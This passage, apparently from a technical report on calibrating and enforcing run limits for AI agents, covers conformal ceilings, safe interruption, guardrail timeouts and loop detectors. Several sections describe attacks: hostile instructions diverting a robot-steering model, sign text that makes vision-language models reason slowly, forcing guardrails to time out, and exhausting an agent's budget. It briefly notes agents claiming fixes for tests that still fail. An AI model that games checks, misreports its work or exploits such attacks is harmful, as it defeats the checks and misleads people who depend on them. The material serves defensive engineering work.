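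Statisticians call this method *conformal prediction* and call its assumption, that the old and new runs are interchangeable, *exchangeability*. The guaranteed 5% is an average over all the lists of runs an owner might have collected, so the rate for a particular list can be higher or lower. With 19 runs, about one owner in seven gets a ceiling that stops more than 10% of normal runs. With 199 runs, the share of normal runs stopped is nearly always between 2% and 9%.

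The method doesn't determine *α*, and 5% is only a convention from statistics. In the worked example, 5% would set the ceiling at 62 steps and result in a cost of $2.30 per run, more than twice the minimum. The best ceiling in that example corresponds to an *α* of 0.64%, which takes more than 150 runs to calibrate. An owner with fewer runs has to use a higher *α* or assume a shape for the distribution and extrapolate.

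Chen and colleagues used the rank formula, with *α* at 5%, to set the token grants for subtasks in their gateway system. They calibrated the grants separately for each model and each domain of a customer-service benchmark, using the credit each subtask needed, including reservations. A ceiling calibrated only on the tokens used would have been too low, as it would for the run of ten calls in the earlier example.

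On 127 normal test tasks, agents succeeded about as often with these budgets as without them (76% in both cases with one model, and 86% versus 83% with the other). This is encouraging, but the system had a recovery pool that could restart stopped subtasks, so we can't tell from this result how many false stops the budgets caused.

The team expressly claims no finite-sample guarantee, which is sensible given how little data it had. Its rule treats an unfinished training task as infinitely long, so two unfinished tasks among the 58 in the banking domain would make calibration impossible. Yet the agent without budgets solved only 45% of the banking test tasks. If the team applied the rule as written, the calibration runs must have gone much better than the test runs. The smallest domain had only three training tasks, but the formula uses the fourth-largest value.

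A related method controls the average cost. *CodeRescue* (2026), which describes software that chooses how to retry failed coding tasks, uses it to keep the average cost of recovery within a budget. The method adds one imaginary run with the worst possible cost to the *n* measured ones and requires the average of all *n* + 1 to fit the budget. If 99 recoveries cost $0.90 on average and none can cost more than $10, the adjusted average is (99 × $0.90 + $10)/100, or about $0.99. This suits an owner who worries about the monthly bill, but it doesn't guarantee any limit on how often good runs get cut off.

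### When the calibration fails

The guarantee depends on new runs being like the old ones, and ordinary changes can break it.

**An old limit has already cut off the long runs.** The records of these runs are *censored*, meaning they show that a run needed at least as many steps as the limit, but not how many. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) points out that an evaluation has to account for censored observations explicitly. If they are left out, each recalibration lowers the ceiling further. Suppose the agent in the worked example has had a ceiling of 50 steps, which stops 7.7% of good runs. If its owner calibrates a new ceiling at *α* = 5% using only the runs that finished, the new ceiling is 38 steps and stops 12.3% of good runs. A second recalibration lowers the ceiling to about 32 steps, which stops 16.7%.

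Treating the cut-off runs as infinitely long, as Chen and colleagues do, at least exposes the problem. With 7.7% of the values infinite, the 5% rule normally selects one of them and returns no ceiling. The owner then has to raise the limit for a while, preferably with somebody watching, and record how long the runs take. Statistical methods can correct for censoring by giving extra weight to long runs that escaped it, but if the old limit stopped every run that reached step 50, there are no such runs to weight.

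**The tasks change.** *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) notes that the bound of a calibrated rule for cutting short a model's reasoning does not carry over to a field where the reasoning has a different typical length. In the worked example, if users bring larger jobs and the median doubles to 24 steps, the ceiling of 145 stops 3.6% of good runs instead of 0.64%. A ceiling of 62 would stop 17% instead of 5%.

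A token ceiling that suits one model may be too low for another. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. The three most capable models used 42% as many tokens as the other five on the easiest tasks, and between 61% and 86% as many on the harder half. An owner who moves simple work to a cheaper, less capable model may therefore need to more than double the ceiling. These figures are averages over groups of models and include failed runs, so they are a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size for any particular switch.

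**A change to the software around the model can make the same limit stop more runs.** The best evidence comes from *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026), a study of coding agents. In one experiment, a small model attempted 231 tasks four times each under a five-minute limit. Another arm kept the model, tasks and limit the same, but the software left the model's earlier reasoning out of every request. The average run went from 78 seconds to 137, and the share of runs that ended unsolved at the limit rose from 1.8% to 11.5%. Nguyen detected no change in the share of tasks solved, but the results don't rule out a loss of up to 5 percentage points. A developer who watched only the success rate might not have noticed that the limit was stopping about six times as many runs.

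A hundred runs of the same nightly job are weaker evidence about next month's work than a hundred unrelated runs, because the repeated runs are not independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related problem within a run, where each step depends on the steps before it, so guarantees for single steps don't add up to a guarantee for the whole run. Calibrating on one number per run, such as its total length, avoids that problem, but the runs are still not independent of each other.

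### What limits did in experiments

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, gave agents 20 turns and 20,000 tokens per task and sorted the failures by cause. Hitting one of the limits accounted for 45% of the failures in a set of retail tasks and 83% in a set of customer-records tasks. The numbers behind these percentages are small: 5 of 11 failures and 5 of 6, all with the model GPT-4.1 and 30 tasks in each set. The limits therefore ended about one task in six. (The text of the study also attributes 88% of the retail failures to another cause, which can't be right alongside the 45%. The counts give 6 of 11, or 55%.)

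Song and colleagues checked that every task could be solved within the limits, but an agent that takes a longer route is not necessarily running away. In the customer-records tasks, one tool returned a long list of cases, sometimes more than 200, and the agent had to copy out the whole list to pass it to the tool that calculated an average. In the retail tasks, agents spent four to seven turns just fetching the customer's profile and orders.

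The team then changed the tools so that one call replaced two. Under the same limits, three of the five stopped tasks in each set now succeeded. Those six look like false stops, though the agent might have solved some of them on a second attempt even with the old tools. The team never tried higher limits, so we don't know how many of the ten runs would have finished under them. Still, the results show that a developer whose agents keep hitting a ceiling should check the tools before raising it.

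Nguyen's records cover far more runs. The time limit stopped 12.6% of 570 runs with a large model, Gemma 4 31B, and 0.3% of 4,082 runs with a much smaller one, E4B. Runs averaged 278 seconds with the large model and 75 with the small one. The small model rarely needed the full time because, even when it failed, it usually declared the work done before the limit. That was how 97% of its unsolved runs ended, and in 93% of the unsolved runs it had submitted a fix that the tests rejected, so neither a higher nor a lower ceiling would have helped with those.

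The comparison is weaker than it looks from the number of runs, because the two models worked on different tasks, on different machines and under different limits. The time limit stopped 8.7% of the large model's 104 runs on tasks from the small model's collection, so the tasks don't explain the whole gap, but the machines still differed. The study also doesn't show how many of the stopped runs would have solved their tasks with a longer limit. The only set of runs that might have helped had a ten-minute limit and solved 18 of 30 tasks, but Nguyen could no longer retrieve the individual results. The study is a single-author preprint, and AI agents wrote its code and analysis, though the individual results of the other runs are public.

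In both of Nguyen's groups, solved runs were shorter than unsolved ones, at 231 seconds against 341 for the large model and 45 against 84 for the small one. A ceiling calibrated on all runs will therefore tend to be higher than one calibrated only on solved runs. The limit exaggerates this difference a little for the large model, because the runs it stops are long and usually unsolved.

*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) reports the kind of test that the other two studies lack. Its agents had a token budget for turning a model's abilities into a cheap, reusable product. In the original runs, 48 of 60 products performed clearly worse than the model did when it answered directly. The researchers then repeated the experiment without stopping the agents when the budget ran out. Some agents improved substantially, but most still fell short, and some had handed in poor work long before the budget mattered.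 The agents were still told their budgets, so a few may have held back to stay within them. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the limit caused a failure just because the run hit it.

Some runs could not have finished under any limit. Shi and colleagues found four benchmark tasks in which the agent's environment never produced the events the grading program was waiting for, so every attempt timed out, whatever the agent did. Raising the ceiling for such tasks only makes each failure more expensive.

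An owner can test several ceilings to find the point at which a higher one stops helping. *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) did this with an agent that answers questions about long videos, using questions chosen because they tended to cause loops. When the agent reached the limit, the software made it answer with what it had.

| Step limit | Accuracy | Mean tokens per question |
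|---|---|---|
| 75 | Below the peak | 37,500 |
| 125 | 43.8% | Between the two |
| 150 | 42.9% | 44,700 |

Accuracy was highest at 125 steps, but the margins of error for all the limits overlapped, so the only clear effect of going from 75 to 150 was 19% more tokens. The forced answer helps explain this because it turns a false stop from a total loss into a slightly worse answer. In the cost formula, that means a much smaller *V* and therefore a lower best ceiling. The result wouldn't apply to a task where a half-finished answer is worthless, such as a database migration.

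### Why a ceiling goes out of date

A ceiling that fitted last year's runs may not fit this year's, because people give agents larger jobs as the models improve. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks this growth with the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person needs for the task, which is only loosely related to how long an agent runs. A job that takes a person a day might take an agent 20 minutes or, with slow tools, two days. A doubling of the horizon is therefore a reason to measure run lengths again rather than to double the ceiling.

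A legitimate job can now be very large. In July 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) described how Anthropic's Claude models ported Bun, a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The port took 11 days and about 50 agent workflows. Sumner, who created Bun, works for Anthropic, which owns it, and he used a model that wasn't yet on sale, so the case shows what was possible under favourable conditions.

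Bun's 11-day rewrite was done in shorter pieces. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Sumner split the main rewrite among four groups of 16 agents, which worked through 535,496 lines of code in about two days. Each change was reviewed twice before it went in. Fixing about 1,600 compiler errors then took about another 12 hours. Because the work was split up, it could have been done under a moderate ceiling on each agent's run, but a cap of ten parallel agents, or a daily budget based on a normal day, would have stopped it. For this kind of work, shared limits become too low before per-agent limits do, and an owner can raise them for one approved job alone.

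Better models can also make a ceiling too high. If a new model finishes the same work in half the steps, the old ceiling is twice as high as it needs to be, and a runaway can use all of it. Nobody complains about this, because no good run fails, whereas a ceiling that is too low soon angers users. Other improvements can make a ceiling too low. When Song and colleagues helped agents find complete patient records in a set of medical tasks, failures from missing data fell from ten to none, but four tasks now hit the limits because the agents were reading more.

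A simple check on the ceiling is to track the share of runs that reach it. In the worked example, a ceiling of 145 steps would stop about 1.6% of all runs, made up of the 1% that are runaways and the 0.6% that are good but unusually long. Even at this ceiling, which is the best one for the example, about four in ten stopped runs would be good. If the median length doubled, the share stopped would rise to about 4.6%, and the best ceiling would move to about 235 steps. The share can rise because runaways have become more common or because good runs have become longer. These call for opposite responses, so someone has to read a sample of the stopped runs to tell which has happened.

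## When a tight ceiling breaks work that safety depends on

The cost formula for choosing a ceiling puts a number on the harm from each false stop. That works for a late report or a wasted hour, but some stops endanger people or leave a system worse off than if the agent had never started. Delay can be dangerous when a robot or vehicle has to act within seconds, so a limit helps, provided that something safe happens when it trips. Interrupting a database migration can do more damage than never starting it. When a safety check runs out of time or money, the system has to go ahead unchecked or refuse, and either choice can hurt someone.

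### When lateness is the danger

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, tested how long a robot should have to finish a task by comparing limits of 60, 80, 100, 120 and 150 seconds per trial. OpenAI's GPT-4o steered a simulated robot towards a red can in a room. At each step, the model received an instruction, a camera image and a map of distances from a laser scanner, and replied with a movement. In some trials, the team replaced instructions with hostile ones.

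The 60- and 80-second limits cut off more runs early in the harder conditions, especially when the hostile instructions subtly diverted the robot from its goal. Limits of 120 and 150 seconds mostly allowed more retries, which seldom turned a failure into a success. The team chose 100 seconds, enough for roughly 15 to 25 decisions, because runs of more than about 25 steps almost never succeeded. The team doesn't give success rates for each limit, so the size of the differences is unknown.

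The study also measured only whether the robot finished, not whether any single decision came too late. A model call took about 4.7 seconds in normal conditions and up to 7.1 seconds under attack with the team's defences switched on. A slow robot in a virtual room can wait that long, but a car at 50 km/h travels 65 metres in 4.7 seconds. A limit on the whole run cannot prevent such delays, so a machine that moves among people also needs a time limit on each decision.

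How much delay a system can absorb depends on more than the model. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of attacks that slow AI systems down, give a simple formula. Suppose a system normally takes *T* seconds from camera image to action, has a deadline of *D* seconds, and spends a share *f* of its time on the model. If the model becomes *A* times slower and nothing else changes, the total time is *T*(1 + *f*(*A* − 1)). The system therefore misses its deadline when

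*A* > 1 + (*D*/*T* − 1)/*f*.

A hypothetical delivery vehicle normally takes 2 seconds per decision, 1.6 of them for the model, so *f* is 1.6/2 = 0.8. If its deadline is 6 seconds, it misses the deadline when the model takes more than 3.5 times as long as usual.

Slowdowns of that size are possible. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) found that certain text placed in a scene, such as on a sign, can make a vision-language model reason at length before it gives a driving decision. These models take in both images and text. They tested four texts on 3,000 road images with three models. The largest average slowdown from a single text was 6.96 times, which would stretch the delivery vehicle's decision to 11.5 seconds.

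That figure comes from the model on which the team developed the texts. On the other two models, the strongest texts caused slowdowns of 3.11 and 2.24 times, which the delivery vehicle would survive. When the team printed a text and filmed it with a robot's camera in an office, the slowdowns ranged from 2.03 to 4.74 times. (The study also reports 16.75 times for one text on a subset of 100 images, but the same text stayed below 6.96 on the full set.)

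The team did not test a moving vehicle, so the results are evidence of delay but not of accidents. SlowTrack, an attack on the software that follows objects from one camera frame to the next, provides some evidence that delay can cause accidents. Gu and colleagues report that simulated vehicles crashed in about 95% of tests under SlowTrack, compared with about 30% under earlier attacks. They add that a vehicle that stops safely when a result is late would lose service instead of colliding.

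Han and colleagues propose a similar remedy. The software gives the model a time and token budget and, as the budget runs low, switches to a bounded fallback: a partial answer in a fixed format, an early end to the reasoning, or a smaller model that returns only the driving decision. They haven't tested this, but the reasoning is sound. A token limit alone isn't enough, because a model that reasons first and decides last will have produced no decision when the limit cuts it off.

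The deadline has to include the time the fallback takes. If the delivery vehicle's fallback takes 0.6 seconds and the rest of its system takes 0.4, the software must cut the model off after 5 seconds. Past run lengths are the right basis for most ceilings, but not for this one. If ordinary replies often take longer than 5 seconds, the owner needs to use a faster model or slow the vehicle down, because raising the limit would bring back the late decisions.

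A fallback also has to suit the machine. *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026) describes a controller for mobile-phone networks that keeps running the last validated plan when its language model times out. The design keeps the model out of the part of the system that has to react quickly. An old plan for sharing radio capacity may stay roughly right for some time, but a vehicle following an outdated steering plan can be in danger within a second.

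### When interruption is the danger

A ceiling can stop an agent between two actions that belong together. In this invented example, an agent moves an online shop's 100,000 customer accounts to a new database in six stages.

1. It closes the shop to new orders, so that no data changes during the move.
2. It copies the first 50,000 accounts.
3. It emails those customers a link for setting a password on the new system.
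4. It copies the other 50,000 accounts.
5. It emails the remaining customers.
6. It connects the shop to the new database and reopens it.

The run reaches its ceiling during stage 4, and the software kills the agent at once. The shop is left closed, and half the customers have a link to a system that isn't in use. If the agent kept its record of the work only in its context, that record may be gone. Letting the run continue might have cost a few dollars, but the shop now loses every order until somebody notices and reopens it.

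It is also unclear how much of the second half reached the new database. The database may have finished the copy after the agent stopped waiting for a reply, or stopped partway. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) makes the same point about web services, where an error message alone does not prove that a request had no effect. Whoever takes over has to check the database before repeating anything.

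**A grace period** is a fixed interval between the order to stop and the forced shutdown. During it, the software starts no new work but lets the current call finish. The shutdown order recommended earlier cancels calls in progress, which suits a runaway agent but not a half-finished write. With a two-minute grace period, the copy in stage 4 could finish and everyone would know that all 100,000 accounts had arrived, though the shop would still be closed.

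Checkpoints let an agent resume from its last saved state instead of starting again, but they don't undo its actions in the world. If the agent last saved its state after stage 2, the new run will repeat stage 3, and 50,000 people will get a second email. If stage 3 sent payments instead, the agent would pay everyone twice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes this kind of duplication and reports that only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any way to roll back.

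A log of irreversible actions can prevent some duplicates. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes ACRFence, a prototype that keeps such a log and applies it whenever software restores an agent. ACRFence protects only actions that someone has identified as irreversible. Each request can also carry a unique number so that the receiving service can ignore repeats. This works only if the service keeps a record of the numbers, and *Evidence-Guided Recovery* points out that the agent's side can't supply that record if the service lacks it.

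**Compensating actions** undo what the agent has done. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) draws on an older idea from databases, the *saga*, which splits a long operation into small ones and pairs each with an action that reverses it. For the shop, the compensating actions would delete the copied accounts and reopen the shop on the old database. Nothing can unsend an email, so the best available action is a second email telling customers to ignore the first. A compensating action can also fail, or need a permission that the agent lacks.

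Developers should write these pairs in advance. *Robust Agent Compensation* criticises an earlier system for prompting a language model to find the right compensating action and its inputs, since the model may invent them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that when several agents work on the same data, undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others. If a second agent had already begun to correct addresses in the new database, deleting the copied accounts would destroy its work.

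**A reserved closing budget** pays for all this. Undoing or completing the move takes steps and money, and an agent that has reached its ceiling has neither. The software can hold some back with a simple rule. Let *R* be the steps left in the budget, *s* the most steps that the next stage can take, and *r* the most steps needed to reach a safe state if the run stops during that stage or just after it. The agent may start the stage only if

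*R* ≥ *s* + *r*.

Suppose the shop's agent has a ceiling of 60 steps and has used 40 when it reaches stage 4. Copying the accounts can take 15 steps, and then undoing or completing the move to reach a safe state can take another 8. The agent could need 23 steps and has only 20 left, so the software doesn't start the copy. It uses up to 8 steps to clean up, and the run ends by step 48 with the shop open on its old database. Without the rule, the copy could have ended at step 55, leaving only 5 steps, too few to guarantee a safe finish.

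The reserve should cover only a fixed list of closing actions, preferably carried out by ordinary code. Otherwise, a runaway agent gets eight more steps. The reserve doesn't help if the machine crashes or another limit kills the container without warning, so a separate program should alert someone when the shop has been closed for too long.

Undoing the work is the wrong way to close some operations. Suppose an agent is cutting 30 infected computers off a company's network and reaches its ceiling after 18. Reconnecting the 18 would give them back to the attacker, and the 12 still connected can keep spreading the infection. The closing budget should cover cutting off the other 12, or at least sending a person an urgent message that lists them.

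Developers can sometimes design a task so that it has no dangerous halfway state. Suppose an agent is reconciling a patient's medicines after a hospital stay, and the ceiling stops it after it has cancelled the old blood thinner but before it has entered the new one. The patient's list now contains neither. If the agent entered the new one first, a stop could leave both on the list. It is safer for the agent to draft all the changes and for a clinician to approve them in a single action. If the run stops before approval, the old list stays in force.

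The argument for these precautions is based on how such software works, not on a documented accident. The three reported runaways described earlier involved missing limits rather than limits that interrupted a job partway through. A higher ceiling would make interruptions rarer, but crashes and power cuts would still cause some. An operation that is dangerous to leave half done therefore needs a safe way to stop, whatever its ceiling.

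### When the safety check runs out

Many systems use fixed rules or a second model to check an agent's actions before carrying them out. These checks, often called *guardrails*, delay everything the agent does, so they have time limits too. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) sets a target of under a tenth of a second for nine out of ten checks, so that users don't notice the wait.

Some kinds of check are much more likely to exceed a limit than others. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured how much time guardrails added to a robot's task. Fixed rules added practically none, and guardrails that called a small specialised model once per check added between 0.12 and 0.60 seconds per task. A guardrail that used a language model to reason about every movement added 22.81 seconds.

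When a check doesn't finish in time, a system that *fails open* lets the action through, and a system that *fails closed* blocks it. The two designs often harm different people, as these invented cases show.

| Unfinished check | Harm if the system fails open | Harm if the system fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud check on a payment | An account holder may lose money to a thief | An honest customer's rent arrives late |
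| Search for people in a robot's path | The robot may hit a bystander | The robot's user has to wait |
| Security scan of a software update | Users may receive a dangerous flaw | Users wait longer for an urgent repair |

Failing open usually shifts the risk to people who are affected by the action but didn't choose it. Failing closed first affects the person who wanted the work done, and they are likely to complain. So an owner who listens only to complaints will tend to choose failing open, even where it does more harm overall.

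A rough calculation can guide the choice. Let *q* be the share of timed-out actions that are harmful, *H* the cost of letting a harmful one through and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Failing closed costs less on average when

*q* > *B*/(*H* + *B*).

If blocking a harmless payment costs $20 and letting a fraudulent one through costs $10,000, failing closed is better when more than 0.2% of the timed-out payments are fraudulent. That share has to be measured among timed-out payments because it may be far higher than the share among all payments. A thief who knows how to slow the check can make a fraudulent payment time out. Gu and colleagues cite work in which attackers trap a guardrail in extended reasoning, so this isn't a remote possibility.

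*H* and *B* differ from one action to another, so a system doesn't need the same rule for all of them. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) proposes failing closed for high-risk actions. Lower-risk actions may go ahead, but the system must record them and send them for review. If the check keeps timing out, the whole deployment switches to a reduced mode so that one slow component doesn't hold up everything else. The prototype shows that the design can run but doesn't measure how much harm the design prevents.

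Blocking an action can be dangerous when a robot is already moving or gripping something. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for controlling what robots may do, therefore fails closed for ordinary work but approves a few emergency actions in advance. The robot may stop, release a dangerous grip, return to a marked safe position or ask a person for help, each under its own narrow conditions. The design also guards against the robot carrying out the model's unchecked command when the checking program crashes.

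Other designs send a blocked action to a person. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a design in which the agent may revise a rejected tool call a limited number of times before the guardrail blocks it permanently and sends a person the full interaction history. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) covers an agent that supervises a simulated chemical process. If its review loop runs out of attempts, the system escalates the case when it has a previously accepted target, and otherwise raises an error. Both designs assume that someone is available to respond. If no one is on duty overnight, escalation may amount to failing closed until the day shift arrives.

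A check also needs its own budget. If it shares the agent's, a long run can use up the money for checking just when the agent has gone wrong.

### The case against relying on caps

Gu and colleagues give several reasons not to treat hard limits as a complete defence. A cap on reasoning can cut off valid answers, mostly for people with the hardest questions. A cap on the number of objects a vehicle's software tracks can discard real objects in a crowded street. In one experiment their survey covers, the cap that removed nearly all of an attack's slowdown also removed 58% of genuine detections in normal scenes.

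A cap can also shut out legitimate heavy users, because their work uses as many resources as an attack does. An attacker can find the limit by submitting longer and longer jobs until one fails, and then send many jobs just below that length. The survey warns that attackers can stay within every separate limit and still overload the system as a whole.

Anyone who knows an agent's limit can stop a run by giving the agent enough work to reach it. Suppose a company's purchasing agent reads suppliers' offers in order of arrival and has a ceiling of 60 steps. A supplier who sends an early offer with 70 attachments may use up all the steps before the agent opens any competitor's offer. The supplier can do this without breaking into any system, and a lower ceiling would make it easier. If all the company's agents share a daily budget, the same trick can also stop work unrelated to purchasing.

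Attackers can abuse safe stops in the same way. The survey describes an attack in which short spoken phrases resembling safety warnings halted robots in up to 98.3% of attempts. The attack exploits a protective response without exhausting any budget, so a fallback that stops the machine needs as much testing against misuse as the limit that triggers it.

The main reply to these objections is that a shared service without a cap can fail for everyone. A study led by the survey's first author examined a system where a small model on each device passes uncertain cases to a larger model in the cloud. An attack multiplied demand on the cloud by only 2.16, but because the service was already near capacity, the 99th-percentile response time for legitimate requests became 2.26 to 12.8 times as long. Heavy and light users alike had to wait behind the attacker's requests.

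In the same study, a cap on total requests from all unauthenticated users cut that response time from about 1.7 seconds to 0.085 seconds during a flood of requests from many false identities. But the cap also made the cloud reject 52.1% of legitimate unauthenticated requests, up from 2.8%.

When that system rejected a request, the small model on the device answered instead. In the study's model of the system, overall accuracy on legitimate requests fell from 89.7% to 85.5%. Waiting 1.7 seconds may be better than a wrong answer for an app that sorts holiday photographs, but a car at 50 km/h travels 24 metres in that time, so a faster, slightly less accurate answer may be much safer.

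Gu and colleagues don't conclude that owners should remove their caps. They call hard enforcement the most direct way to bound the work a system accepts, partly because a cap doesn't have to recognise an attack. In one study they cite, attacks got past three kinds of detector between 98.4% and 99.8% of the time. Caps do the least harm to legitimate work when that work has a natural maximum, such as the number of objects that fit on a road. A reasoning limit is harder to set because nobody knows how difficult the next legitimate question will be.

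The cloud system also reserved part of its capacity for authenticated clients and served them first, so the flood couldn't crowd them out. A company can do the same with its agents' daily budget by setting aside a share for work that would be dangerous to stop. In the earlier example, the purchasing agent could then exhaust only the general share, and the agent working to contain the cyberattack could continue.

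## Detecting repetition and lack of progress

The detectors behind soft signals range from comparing short codes, which takes the least computation, to having a second language model read the run, which takes the most. All of them work from a record of calls, results, times and charges that the software keeps outside the model.

### Counting identical calls

The simplest detector has three steps.

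1. When the model requests a tool, the software joins the tool's name and arguments into one string and computes its *hash*, a short code that is the same for identical strings and almost certainly different for any others.
2. It adds the hash to a list of the last *W* calls and drops the oldest one.
3. If the new hash now appears in the list at least *m* times, the alarm trips.

Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that runs from the command line and uses this method with *W* = 20 and *m* = 3. The check comes before the tool runs, so the third identical call never takes place. OpenDev first warns the model, and if the same call comes back, it pauses and asks the user whether to allow it. (The pseudocode leaves out the warning and pauses at once.)

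Bui added the detector after watching agents make the same call over and over, for example to read a file that didn't exist. OpenDev already had a cap on iterations and a counter of consecutive reads, but Bui found both too coarse because they respond to any repeated use of a type of tool, not just identical calls, and only after many more iterations. The first criticism fits the read counter better than the cap, which counts iterations whatever tools are used. The second applies to any limit high enough to let long, healthy runs finish. OpenDev catches identical repeats within three calls because *m* is set to 3, not as a measured result.

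The window also catches longer patterns. If an agent repeats a cycle of *L* different calls, the first call occurs for the third time at call 2*L* + 1. For a cycle of nine calls, that is call 19, which still fits in the window. A cycle of ten needs 21 calls, which don't fit, so the alarm never trips.

Developers who copy this method should count only the hash of the current call. As written, Bui's pseudocode checks whether any hash appears three times in the window, so after one alarm it would raise another on the next call, even if that call is different.

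### Comparing the results as well

A repeated call can be useful if its result has changed, so the next detector waits for the result and hashes it together with the call. Because of this wait, the software can no longer block the last repeat before it runs, which matters if the call sends a payment.

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, define a loop in this way. (They are not the team behind the token gateway.) Let *a*ₜ be the call at step *t*, *o*ₜ its result, and κ a function that puts calls into a standard form, so that spacing and the order of arguments don't matter. Step *t* is a *looping action* if

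(κ(*a*ₜ), *o*ₜ) = (κ(*a*ᵢ), *o*ᵢ) for some earlier step *i*.

The results must match byte for byte. A run counts as looping if it contains at least one looping action, and the *loop rate* is the share of runs that loop. In one example, an agent was counting clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same position each time, because it hadn't marked that server as visited.

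The team measured loop rates on 300 tasks from CodeGym, which turns programming problems into puzzles that an agent solves through tool calls. The agents either kept their full history or had the software replace older steps with a summary.

| Model | Loop rate, full history | Loop rate, with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
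| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% |

A single repeat is enough to count towards these rates, so they don't measure how often agents run away. The summaries also began unusually early, at 4,096 tokens for the Qwen and Llama models and 1,400 for Gemini. When the team lowered the threshold for Qwen3-8B to 2,048 tokens, its loop rate rose to 64.7%. An agent with a context of several hundred thousand tokens would summarise far less often.

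Losing the record of a call clearly makes the model more likely to repeat it, though. The team rebuilt 300 points in the Qwen3-8B runs, with and without the record of the latest completed call. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. This supports the earlier point that a summary can make an agent repeat a failed attempt. It is also the reason to keep the detector's list outside the context, where no summary can shorten it.

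A detector that flags repeated calls without comparing their results would raise many false alarms. In the Qwen3-8B runs with summarised history, 29.9% of repeated calls returned something new. With the full history, more than half did, as repeats with a new result made up 8.9% of all actions and repeats with an old result made up 6.6%.

A new result does not necessarily mean progress. With the full history, the odds of failure were 1.62 times as high in runs that contained a looping action, and 2.00 times as high in runs that contained a repeat with a new result. Hard tasks take more steps, which gives both kinds of repeat more chances to occur, so neither figure shows that repeating causes failure.

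A single loop is also weak grounds for ending a run. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working with summaries, failed 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the others, so about half the looping runs still succeeded. In another test, the software ended Qwen3-8B's runs as soon as a detector judged them stuck. The average run length fell from 15.0 steps to 13.1, and the share of tasks solved fell from 25.1% to 21.7%. With 300 tasks, the drop in tasks solved could be due to chance, but the reduction in steps was also small.

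Blocking repeat calls saved even less. In this test, the software refused any call the agent had already made and returned the earlier result with a warning. The agent still proposed repeat calls in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the block, and used slightly more tokens. This kind of block protects the service behind the tool, but the owner still pays for the tokens used to generate each refused call.

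Chen, Singh and colleagues mainly use the detector for training. From each looping run, they took the looping action as a bad example and the first later action that broke the loop as a good one. They then trained the model to prefer the good action in the same situation, with no human labels. After training on 8,000 such pairs, Qwen3-8B's loop rate with summaries fell from 57.3% to 6.1% and its runs shortened from 15.0 steps to 4.7, while it solved about as many tasks as before. Part of the change comes from the model giving its final answer sooner. At points where it had previously looped, it declared the task done 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%. Training also raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 37.7% to 44.8%.

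The benefit shrank in unfamiliar settings. In ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on a wider mix of examples still looped in 83.5% of tasks, down from 96.5%. Such training makes alarms rarer, but owners still need the detector.

### Finding short cycles

A cycle detector compares whole sequences of calls, whereas a count of identical calls ignores what happens between them. After each call, the detector checks whether the last *p* calls match the *p* calls before them in the same order, and it raises an alarm if they match for any *p* from 1 to, say, 5. A stricter version requires three matching blocks in a row or also compares the results.

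The whole block has to repeat, so an agent can run the same test after each of ten different edits without being flagged. The weakness is that one changed argument anywhere in the block prevents a match.

Chen, Singh and colleagues measured the shortest pattern of this kind, in which a tool's arguments go from A to B and back to A within three calls. With the full history, it appeared in 3.3% of Qwen3-8B's tasks, and the odds of failure in those tasks were about three times as high. That is roughly ten tasks in each set of 300, too few to say much about how well the pattern predicts failure. Calls that merely resembled earlier ones appeared in 75.7% of tasks, and more often in the solved ones, so loosening the match to catch reworded calls would also flag a lot of healthy work.

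### Checking whether anything outside has changed

The next detector tracks the effects of the agent's calls instead of the calls themselves. After each step, the software checks something outside the agent that the task should change, such as the files in a project, the number of reconciled ledger entries or the number of passing tests. It checks this state directly because the agent may report fixing a test that still fails. If the state hasn't changed in the last *k* steps, the alarm trips.

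A change in state is weak evidence of progress. The DN42 agent created duplicate servers each time it redeployed its template, so a detector monitoring the list of servers would have recorded a change every time. An agent that oscillates between the same states also changes its files constantly. It is better to require a state that is new to the run or a new best score, such as the most tests passed so far.

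This detector can catch a run in which every call is different, but it needs some visible output to measure. A coding agent may have good reason to read 15 files before it edits one, and a research agent may change nothing until it writes its report. For the research agent that reads ninety articles, the software could count the questions it has answered with a source, but somebody has to define that measure and write the code for it.

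### One trace through four detectors

In this invented trace, a coding agent adds a line to pass test 1, which breaks test 2, and then removes the line. Version A of the file lacks the line and version B has it.

| Step | Call | Result | File afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the file | Text of the file | A |
| 2 | Run the tests | Test 1 fails | A |
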